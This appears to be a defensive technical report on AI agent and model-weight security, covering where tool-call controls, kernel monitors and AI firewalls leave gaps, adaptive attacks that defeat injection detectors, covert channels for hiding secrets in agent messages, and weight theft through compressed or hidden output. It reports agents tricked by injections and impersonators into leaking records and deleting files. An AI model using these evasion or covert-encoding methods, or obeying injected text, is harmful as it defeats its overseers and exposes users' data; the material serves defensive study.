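A program, rather than a language model, replayed the same actions through a harness called Pi under every arrangement, so differences in the results came from the controls. Before a run could start, the control had to refuse a forbidden action and record the refusal. A separate sensor in the kernel then recorded what actually happened. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. Comparing the two records exposes a control that logs a refusal but lets the action through.

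In the table, an action counts as checked if the control applied its policy to it, even if the policy allowed the action. It counts as blocked if something other than the policy, such as a firewall, stopped it.

| Control | Checked | Blocked | Ran unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | HTTP tool calls only | 0 | All others |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls, direct network traffic blocked | HTTP tool calls only | 2 | All others |
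| Gateway for all tool calls, direct network traffic blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permission rules | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness permission rules and a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel monitor | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Toyoda and colleagues do not say how many of the seven tool calls were HTTP and how many were local, so two rows have no exact count. No control checked more than seven of the 15 actions (47%).

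These figures measure coverage, not protection, so a policy that allows everything would get the same score as a careful one. The percentages also depend on the mix of actions, and a real agent might make far more or far fewer tool calls than direct connections.

### Why a gateway needs other routes closed

The gateway in these runs came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed rules to every tool call it receives. In the simplest arrangement, it received only the calls sent over HTTP. The counts were identical with a second harness, OpenClaw, so the gap was not specific to Pi.

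Suppose the online shop puts a gateway in front of its order server, with a rule that no agent may fetch more than 100 orders at once. The rule works for agents that call the server over HTTP. But a developer may also have installed a local MCP server for the same database. Calls to that server stay on the developer's machine, so the gateway never receives them. An agent that finds the database password can also write a script that queries the database directly, without using MCP.

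Blocking direct network traffic, as the sandboxes for coding agents do, dealt with two more of the 15 actions. Also sending local tool calls through the gateway raised the number it checked to seven. The remaining six actions wrote files, started processes or accessed credentials. They pose a limited risk of data exposure, because a program that has read a credential still has to send it somewhere. It has few ways to do so when the network is closed and every tool call goes through the gateway, although the harness can still include the credential in the next prompt to the model provider.

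Toyoda and colleagues classified several dozen products and research systems by where they sit, and gateways formed the largest group. In their usual configuration, many gateways check only HTTP tool calls, so a company that buys one should plan the network rules at the same time.

### What harness hooks add

A hook or permission rule in the harness covers both local and HTTP tool calls and can take the earlier conversation into account. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the harness as the last point where a programmer can stop a call before it has irreversible effects.

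Some evidence suggests that fixed checks at this point work. Rashidi cites Open Agent Passport, a system that compares each tool call with a policy before the call runs. Its developers reported that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the checking software, which is less safe to assume on an employee's laptop than on a server the security team controls.

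In the guardscope runs, adding a gateway to the harness's own rules did not raise the number of actions checked, because both covered tool calls. The gateway may still be worth having because it applies one set of rules to agents from different makers, and an employee who edits the harness's settings does not change the gateway's.

Harness rules do not cover operations that happen without a tool call, and all eight such operations ran unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example, which is debatable because Claude Code's permission rules can cover those tools. Background processes are a clearer example. A hook can inspect the command that starts a program, but the program may open a connection an hour later without another tool call.

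### What a kernel monitor adds

A program's requests go through the kernel whether or not a tool call led to them. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to attach small programs that record or refuse these requests. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a research system that works this way.

ActPlane checked a different seven actions. It covered all but one of the operations that the harness rules had missed, and it killed a process that its policy forbade. It missed every tool call and a message sent over UDP, which transmits data without first setting up a connection. A kernel monitor could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane had no hooks for some of the channels these actions used.

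A kernel monitor's records are also hard to interpret. They can show that a process opened the shop's order file and then connected to an address, but not which tool call caused this, what the user had asked for or what data the process sent. They also include activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. Installation can be difficult too. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

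Based on the separate runs, harness rules and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Blocking direct network traffic would have stopped the remaining one, a UDP message. Nobody has tested this combination, but it is a better choice than adding a second control that inspects the same tool calls.

Even with full coverage, the quality of the policy would depend on the person who writes it. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey relied on an honest policy author, and that none addressed mistakes in the policy.

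### What an AI firewall does with a message

Some controls go beyond fixed rules and try to recognise sensitive data or attacks in the text. Vendors sell them as guardrails or AI firewalls, and many gateways include one.

Suppose the shop's assistant has drafted an email to a supplier about a late delivery. The firewall first searches the draft for patterns, as ordinary DLP software does. Some API keys begin with a fixed prefix, and card numbers have a known length and end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. About one in ten random numbers of the right length has a correct check digit, so a long order number can trigger a false alarm. Names and addresses have no fixed format, so the firewall needs a language-processing model to find them.

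A classifier, usually a small model trained on ordinary text and known injections, scores the supplier's reply before the assistant reads it. The firewall treats any reply that scores above a chosen threshold as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate emails.

Some products combine several checks. LlamaFirewall, for example, detects attempts to manipulate the model, checks the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and scans for insecure code.

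Based on the results, the firewall can pass the message, hold it for a person to review, block it, or redact the sensitive part and send the rest. Redacting a card number from an email usually does little harm if the detector was wrong, but redacting an argument in a tool call can make the call fail or make the tool act on the wrong record.

### Agent-Sentry: where a tool's arguments came from

A classifier that reads only the text of an email has no information about what the user asked for. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead examines each consequential tool call and the origin of its arguments. It learns what is normal from records of the agent's earlier work.

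Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to pay the bill in a supplier's file. The agent reads an account number from the file and proposes a tool call to make the payment. Agent-Sentry's first layer is a conventional machine-learning model that estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as which tools ran earlier and whether each argument came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.

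The second layer checks sensitive values, such as account numbers and email addresses, against a list from earlier legitimate runs. The supplier's new account number is not on the list and comes from an untrusted file, so the call goes to a third layer, a language model judge. The judge compares the payment with the user's request and checks the passage that supplied the number. It should allow a number from the normal contents of a bill and block one from an instruction for the agent to use a different account.

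Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on recorded runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. It blocked 94.3% of the successful injections and allowed 95.1% of the legitimate runs (95.4% according to the paper's introduction). The rate for legitimate runs is imprecise because the recordings included only 126 of them.

The researchers also built a larger set of 5,380 recorded runs, on which Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. The first layer settled 96.1% of the decisions, and only 3.1% needed the judge, which keeps the cost down. Results were worse for the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often uses values from text that strangers wrote. Agent-Sentry blocked between 6.3% and 8.2% of legitimate runs there.

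Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. A deceived agent may report this wrongly, so the monitor also searches untrusted text for exact copies of the argument's value, but this misses values the agent has reworded. The judge also can't reliably detect a realistic fake bill containing the attacker's account number.

Agent-Sentry examines only tool calls, so it would not have covered EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image address in the assistant's reply without a tool call. A company would need separate protection for links and images in replies.

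### Attackers who adapt

Published detection rates usually come from tests on fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

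Four of the defences were detectors of the kind used in AI firewalls. The researchers ran an automated search that received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The search succeeded in over 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. In a separate competition, more than 500 participants produced 123 successful injections against the detectors' strictest setting.

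The automated search could see the detector's scores, which a company's firewall would not normally send back to an outsider emailing the company. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, so an attacker can practise on a copy. The researchers also allowed generous computing resources, since they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how little computing that would take.

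Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors could not flag such texts without many more false alarms. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. That is a fair reason to install one, provided the company does not relax its other controls.

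Defences inside the model did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

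These results are also a reason to distrust Agent-Sentry's figures, because its test replayed existing attacks that could not adapt to the monitor. Agent-Sentry may hold up better than a text classifier, since an argument still comes from an untrusted source however the injection is worded. An attacker would have to imitate the agent's normal pattern of calls or fool the judge. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. The monitor withstood it, but the testers used a single attack template, so it is still unclear how well such monitors resist adaptive attacks.

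### Hidden data in ordinary text

A message can also contain a secret without containing any text a scanner would recognise. Suppose an attacker controls what the shop's agent writes, and an accomplice receives its delivery notices. If they have agreed that "parcel" means 0 and "package" means 1, each choice of word conveys one bit. The notice reads normally and goes to a permitted recipient. Security researchers call this a covert channel.

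Choosing among n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits. A random 20-character key made of letters and digits contains slightly more than 119 bits, so 120 two-way choices are enough to send it. Besides word choice, invisible characters, the order of fields in structured data, the timing of messages and tiny changes to an image's colours can all carry bits. A covert channel is too slow to be practical for a large database but fast enough for a password.

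*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to destroy covert channels instead of detecting each one. Before a message leaves, the monitor can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel it. Rewriting might remove invisible characters or sort fields into a standard order. It might also replace every synonym in a group with the same word, such as always changing "package" to "parcel", so that an accomplice can't learn anything from which synonym the agent chose.

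To measure what got through, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages and others that tried to recover them. With X as the hidden bit and Y as the recovered one, he calculated their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often the values x and y occur together, p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall, and the sum covers all pairs. The result is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and both values are equally common, and 0 if the receiver can only guess.

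By default, the monitor reduced the capacity of the tested text channels by 60.2% on average. It eliminated invisible characters, lookalike letters and field order as channels, because it can correct these without changing what a person reads. It flagged extra spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data but did not alter the messages, so these channels kept their full capacity.

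With every measure turned on, the measured capacity fell to zero for 14 of the 15 hiding methods across text, images and audio, including all the text channels. The exception was hiding data in an image's average brightness, which the monitor could limit but not eliminate without ruining the picture. Rounding brightness to one of eight levels leaves up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image.

Metere tested his own software against hiding methods that he had chosen, so his result of zero applies only to those 15 methods. A method that uses phrasing outside the monitor's list of synonyms could still work. The monitor can instead have a language model rephrase the whole message, which should destroy more channels, but he left this option out of the measurements because its output varies. Rephrasing also adds cost and another model that an injection could mislead. No monitor can close every channel, because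 an agent can always signal one bit by either sending a message or staying silent.

The full settings would be a nuisance in daily work because rephrasing can change the meaning of a contract clause, and sending messages at fixed intervals delays conversations. In most of the earlier cases, data left through a web address, a public repository or an email, so companies should secure those routes first. A credential proxy is also a simpler way to protect a key than a covert-channel monitor, because the agent never receives the key and so can't encode it.

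### Ten malicious messages in a million

Even an accurate detector can be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious messages but wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Each day, it would catch an average of 9.9 malicious messages and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

The chance that a flagged message is really malicious is

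0.99 × 10 / (0.99 × 10 + 0.005 × 999,990) ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the company needs 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the detector blocks messages automatically, nobody has to review them, but 5,000 legitimate messages fail every day.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching every attack, which would add only one detection every ten days. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate message in 100,000, or 1/500 of the rate in the example. Agent-Sentry's false-alarm rate of nearly 5% is per run, not per message, but at that rate the system would still stop about 490 of every 10,000 legitimate runs.

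The company can also send the detector fewer messages. Suppose fixed rules identify 20,000 messages a day that combine private data with an outside recipient, and all 10 malicious ones are among them. The same detector then raises about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 is real. Two people could review all the alarms in a morning. The fixed rules have to run before the detector, and they work only if the gateway or hook covers the routes those messages take.

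A second detector can reduce false alarms if the company acts only when both agree, but the benefit depends on how different the two are. Classifiers with similar training data tend to flag the same harmless messages. Requiring agreement also means missing more attacks, because an attacker needs to get past only one detector.

The 99% in this example also holds only if today's attacks resemble those in the vendor's test. Once an attacker finds a wording that gets through, the catch rate for copies of it may be close to zero, while false alarms continue at the same rate.

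### The case for an MCP proxy

In May 2026, the NSA described security proxies that parse MCP traffic as limited and still maturing. It said they might offer partial protection but needed particular care where sensitive data was involved. That concern is reasonable because such a proxy handles every tool call in readable form, and often the credentials too.

Vendors offer these products to apply a company's rules to many agents and tool servers without changing each one. Microsoft's toolkit also scans tool definitions for signs of tool poisoning. Microsoft's Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that Microsoft operates, so customers don't have to run their own. Tuskira's gateway keeps the real credentials away from the agent.

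Most of these benefits do not require the proxy to recognise an attack. It can let the support team's agents read orders but not export them, and keep credentials away from agents, without using a classifier. Companies should buy an MCP proxy for those functions and treat its injection detector as a bonus. They can run the detector for a few weeks without blocking anything, count the false alarms on their own traffic, and then decide which messages it should hold.

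A proxy is also a convenient place to keep the logs that the NSA recommends. The NSA advises companies to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and to send the logs to their existing security monitoring. The parameters will often include customer data, so the log needs the same protection as the database. For results, the NSA suggests storing a hash where feasible, which lets investigators confirm whether a particular record was returned without the log holding another copy of it.

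Before relying on a proxy, the company should test its coverage. Toyoda and colleagues have published guardscope's code, but a simpler test needs no special software. An engineer performs one harmless action through each route the company's agents can use, such as a remote tool call, a local tool call, a script that contacts an outside server and a background job. Any action missing from the proxy's log took a route the proxy does not cover.

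## Model weights and encrypted model traffic

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own hardware, outside the owner's safeguards and monitoring. A limit on traffic volume won't stop the theft of a password, but it can do much more to protect weights because they are so large. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, and most of that has to leave the owner's network before the copy is of much use.

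The transfer time in seconds is

t = 8S / R,

where S is the size in bytes and R is the rate in bits per second.

| Data | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer table, 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Small model, 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| Large model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Very large model, 3.6 terabytes | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 333 days |

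At the slowest rate, stealing the one-terabyte model would take three months, which gives a security team time to notice. Stealing the customer table would take only seven minutes, so the rate limit does almost nothing to protect ordinary documents. It also gives little protection to a company that hosts its own small model, which a thief could copy over a weekend.

### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

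Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a limit on outbound bandwidth. The company introduced the Level 3 protections, its second-strictest at the time, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 new security controls, most of them standard practice elsewhere. Anthropic considered the bandwidth limit more unusual and called it experimental and "preliminary".

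The limit restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limit so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also said that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limit was a step towards this. Setting up the limit had already forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which helped its detection work.

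The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls in a risk report. The report says that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest claim than the goal set in 2025. Neither document gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

Two other controls on the February list cover gaps that a bandwidth limit leaves. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, a transfer that might never cross the limited connection. The other blocks requests from unapproved network locations, even those with valid credentials, much like the rule that protected Okta's Salesforce account.

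Little public evidence shows how well the limits work against a real thief. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 contractors misused an API key to reach several models. Nobody took any weights, but the incident didn't test the limits because the contractors used the models through their normal interface.

### How low the limit can go

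A company that sells access to a model has to let the model's answers leave its network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the example of a service that sends out a terabyte a day, an average of 93 megabits a second. A limit on outbound traffic can't be lower than that average without delaying customers' answers. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte model in a day.

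The limit also has to apply to the data centre's total outbound traffic. If each of 10,000 servers can send one megabit a second, a thief who controls them all can take a different piece of the model from each and extract a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

Compressing a model reduces the amount of data a thief has to transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that engineers normally compress a model only as far as it can still run efficiently, but a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage with extra training. The paper reports compressing Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The same amount of training on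 random weights left the score at chance, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed copy.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Their larger test model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only the numerical error in its weights and never tested whether the compressed model worked. A company should plan for roughly 10-fold to 16-fold compression and treat the higher figures as a warning.

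To estimate how long a theft would take, the researchers assumed that the thief hides data in the model's normal replies to accounts the thief controls. The time in days is

T = Mc / (ENs),

where M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. For a model of 3.6 terabytes, they assumed at most 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of at most a tenth. The table shows the times these upper limits give.

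| What each user receives daily | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing in T days is 0.999 to the power T. For text alone, that chance is 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. The detection rate is a guess, and it stays the same however much the thief sends, so the formula overstates a fast thief's chance of finishing. Compressing a model 32-fold would also damage it noticeably. At about 28-fold, Qwen2-1.5B scored 48.4% on MMLU after repair, down from 56.5%. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the numbers of days, and they show that a service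 that sends images or sound has far more room to hide a theft.

It is therefore worth separating the machines that hold the language model from the media servers, which produce images and speech. Brown and colleagues propose limiting the traffic between the two groups as well. The language model then sends only text to the media servers, and its outbound limit can stay at the level text needs.

The company can also compress replies before they leave, which lets it lower the limit without sending customers less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that this is possible because text generally compresses much better than weights. The paper also outlines a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the reply and the most capable model only gives very short answers to its questions. This would leave a thief very little capacity, but customers would get the weaker model's writing,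 with only as much help from the stronger model as a few bits can provide.

Changing the weights has been less successful as a defence. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. A thief can undo much of this, because the rearrangement has to preserve certain products of the weights, which the thief can use to line the pieces up.

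A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights was in use was more successful. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after further training. The watermark could help the owner identify a stolen model and find the server it came from, but it doesn't prevent theft. The tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove it.

None of these measures prevents someone from training another model on a model's answers to imitate it. This does not require the weights, though the imitation is usually clearly worse.

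### Recomputing the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues take a different approach to data hidden in replies. They check whether the model would really have written them.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server then picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number from which a program generates all the later "random" numbers. In one common method, the server picks

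y* = the token i with the largest value of lᵢ/T + gᵢ,

where lᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting for how varied the text should be, and gᵢ is a number generated from the seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. A thief who has taken over the server has to choose some different tokens to encode the stolen data, and those choices show up as mismatches.

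In the proposed system, a separate server logs each prompt, reply and seed. A verification server, which the thief must not control, recomputes a random sample of the log. It runs each prompt and reply through the model together, which gives the scores for every position in a single pass without generating the reply again, and then checks each token against the seed.

Honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change a token's score. The order depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is to result from normal rounding. It accepts the plausible ones and labels the others "suspicious" or "dangerous", depending on how highly the model ranked them.

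The labels limit how much information a thief can send. If the verifier would accept n tokens at some position, the thief can convey at most log₂ n bits there. In most positions only one token is acceptable, so the thief can convey nothing. A suspicious token must be among the model's top eight choices, so it conveys at most 3 bits, whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could convey 17.

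The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the information that could get past the verifier fell below 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. This upper limit applies to any way of encoding the data, so a real thief would probably extract less.

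The paper is inconsistent about its false alarm rate. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the classifier's design implies, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate.

Checking replies takes much less computation than writing them, because processing existing text is typically three to five times as efficient as generating it and the company needs to check only a sample. Suppose a service sends a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, and 1% of them carry stolen data. Of the 500 million messages, 5 million would be bad, so checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of them a day. The company would spend more on a verification server that stays secure even if the main servers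 are compromised. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping this server almost entirely disconnected, or running it on code from before the break-in.

The guarantee also holds only if the thief can't change the log, predict which messages the verifier will check, or send data by another route, such as the timing of replies. The 200-day estimate applies only if the weights can't be compressed. A thief who accepts a slightly damaged copy and compresses it 16-fold would need about 13 days. That still gives a security team far more time than the hour and a half the same theft would take without verification.

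### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a company should combine the classifier's token labels into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule, raising an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous, on simulated streams of 250 replies. The alarm went off on every honest stream in the main comparison and on none of the streams that carried stolen data. The simulated thief used only tokens the model ranked highly, which the classifier labels suspicious, while rounding in the honest streams occasionally produced a token it labels dangerous. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

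The newer monitor looks at how close each mismatch was to a tie. Honest mismatches are common when two tokens are nearly tied and rare otherwise. The monitor first measures how often honest replies contain a mismatch beyond a certain gap, and sets a cautious upper estimate, q, for that rate. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With q = 0.2 and λ = 2.5, a mismatch triples the score and a reply without one halves it. If honest replies trigger the event a fifth of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The full monitor averages seven such scores for different gaps and raises an alarm at 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, is at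 most 1%, provided that the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration. A company that updates its software every week would have to recalibrate just as often.

The monitor caught the same thief in every simulated stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. It did less well against a thief who knows the seed and changes a token only where there is nearly a tie. On Qwen3-32B, it always caught this thief within 250 replies at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest mismatches are more often far from a tie, it never caught this thief within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

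At 0.030 bits per token, even an undetected thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to extract a terabyte. A random 20-character key contains 119 bits, so it would take only about 4,000 tokens, or eight long replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still leak, so the inference server should hold as few as possible.

### Confidential computing

Anthropic also serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves. Its 2025 protections were meant to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this has to include teams at those three companies. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it still relies on the partners to enforce them.

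Confidential computing reduces this reliance. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Before the owner of the weights releases the decryption key, the processor provides an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. If somebody has altered the software, the owner withholds the key.

The technique is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the host machine's software, such as a dishonest cloud administrator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. It requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the protected program, and designs differ in how well they resist physical tampering. It doesn't help if the attacker gets into the program that runs the model, because that program needs the decrypted weights. It also doesn't limit what the program sends out, so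 the owner still needs the bandwidth limit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using such a protected environment for the verification server, which seems a good fit because the server's code is small and changes less often.

Anthropic did not design its 2025 protections to stop state-sponsored attackers who target it specifically, the roughly ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The February 2026 report still excludes all of these and says that defending against nation-state attackers and such insiders would take more security investment than the company had made.

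### What an observer learns from encrypted replies

A bandwidth limit works on encrypted traffic because TLS hides the content of a message but not its size. Someone spying on users, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on the same wireless network, can also measure that size.

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each piece as the model produces it. An observer can therefore record a long series of packet sizes and the times between packets. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers used this data to infer the topic of a user's prompt without decrypting the traffic. A classifier learns which patterns tend to accompany a topic, and the observer then applies it to other people's traffic.

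Some earlier attacks used the lengths of individual tokens, which a service can obscure by sending several tokens together. Others measured delays caused by techniques that speed up the model, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them, so predictable text arrives in quicker bursts. *Whisper Leak* uses the overall pattern of packet sizes and timing, and it also worked on services that group tokens. It identifies the topic of a conversation but doesn't reconstruct the reply.

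Exposing just the topic of a conversation can do harm. An employer might want to know who is asking about trade unions, and a government might want to know who is asking about protests. A classifier can be useful to them even if it misses most of these conversations, as long as the ones it flags are usually about the topic.

The provider can pad messages with meaningless data to disguise their length. Padding every message to the same size hides the sizes completely. Padding by a random amount uses less data but hides less, because the randomness partly averages out over hundreds of messages. Neither method hides the number of messages or the time between them. To hide those, the provider has to send messages at fixed intervals or send the text in larger batches, which makes the reply appear less smoothly.

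Padding also conflicts with a tight bandwidth limit. A 500-token reply contains about 2 kilobytes of text, but it grows to 256 kilobytes if the service sends each token separately and pads every message to 512 bytes. A limit high enough to allow this would let a thief on the inference server send out over a hundred times as much data, and stolen weights are easy to hide in meaningless padding. The provider should therefore add the padding on a separate server, after the text has passed through the limit.

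Customers can partly protect themselves without waiting for the provider. They can turn off streaming when nobody is reading along, as with an agent that sorts the online shop's email overnight. An observer then sees only the total size of the reply and the delay. Sending all employees' requests through one gateway also makes it harder for an observer outside the company's network to tell which conversation belongs to which employee.

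Agent traffic probably reveals more to an observer than chat traffic does. A coding agent may contact the model provider, then a package index, then the provider again, and the server names are usually visible. The order of those connections could reveal what kind of task the agent is doing, even if the provider pads every reply perfectly. Sending the agent's other traffic through a company VPN hides those names from the local network, but the VPN's operator can still see them.

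## A healthcare company's agent fleet: the layers combined

Even if padding hides the topic of a patient's question from an eavesdropper, an agent can still send the patient's record to a stranger. A company with such data therefore needs several controls at once, which security engineers call defence in depth. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one attempt at this, for nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Its author, Saikat Maiti, is vice-president of trust at the healthcare company Commure and also runs nFactor Technologies.

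The agents used OpenClaw. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a Singapore government case study, describes it as an open-source harness that people talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Each agent had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud and reached Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenClaw gives an agent a command line and lets it edit its own instruction files.

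Maiti based his list of threats largely on *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks attacking OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. One agent disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. In another test, an attacker used the owner's display name on Discord. The agent detected the impersonation in the original channel because it checked the user ID, but in a new private channel it accepted the false identity and obeyed orders to delete files and reassign administrator access.

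### Twelve keys in a shell file

On 11 March 2026, an audit agent named Tony examined all nine machines. On one, it found 12 API keys in `.bashrc`, a configuration file that the command line reads when it starts. They included a GitHub token and Bedrock credentials. A second machine had a Bedrock key in its `.bashrc`. Two machines stored the agent's credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

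Tony fixed these four high-severity findings the same day. Four medium findings, all about credential files scattered around the agents' workspaces, were still open when Maiti wrote. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

The fix removed the keys from the shell files but kept backups of those files, and Maiti does not mention replacing the keys. Any program that had already read a key could still use it. The company should have issued new keys and deleted the backups.

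The company had introduced more secure machine images in February and again two days before the audit. Perhaps some machines still ran an older image, or someone had added keys later. A secure image doesn't guarantee that a machine stays secure, especially when the agent can change the machine's configuration, so regular checks are worthwhile.

However, Tony can log in to every machine, so a prompt injection in a file it reads could turn that access against the whole fleet. Maiti acknowledges the problem and suggests ordinary scanning software, or separate systems for finding and fixing faults. A script is safer for these checks because it can search for keys and check file permissions without a language model. A Google log that Tony can't alter records its actions, but the log covers administrative changes in the cloud and may not show the commands Tony runs on a machine.

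### Four layers, mostly still planned

The paper's abstract says the company deployed four layers of protection, but later pages call the full design a "migration target" and describe a fleet that still ran on virtual machines without most of that design.

| Layer | Design | On the machines in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A gVisor sandbox around each agent | A virtual machine per agent, with separate user accounts |
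| Credentials | A proxy beside each agent holds the keys | Keys in files meant to be readable only by their owner |
| Network | A list of destinations for each type of agent | DNS filtering and logs of outbound connections |
| Prompts | Sender details from the harness, labels on untrusted text, written rules | Written rules |

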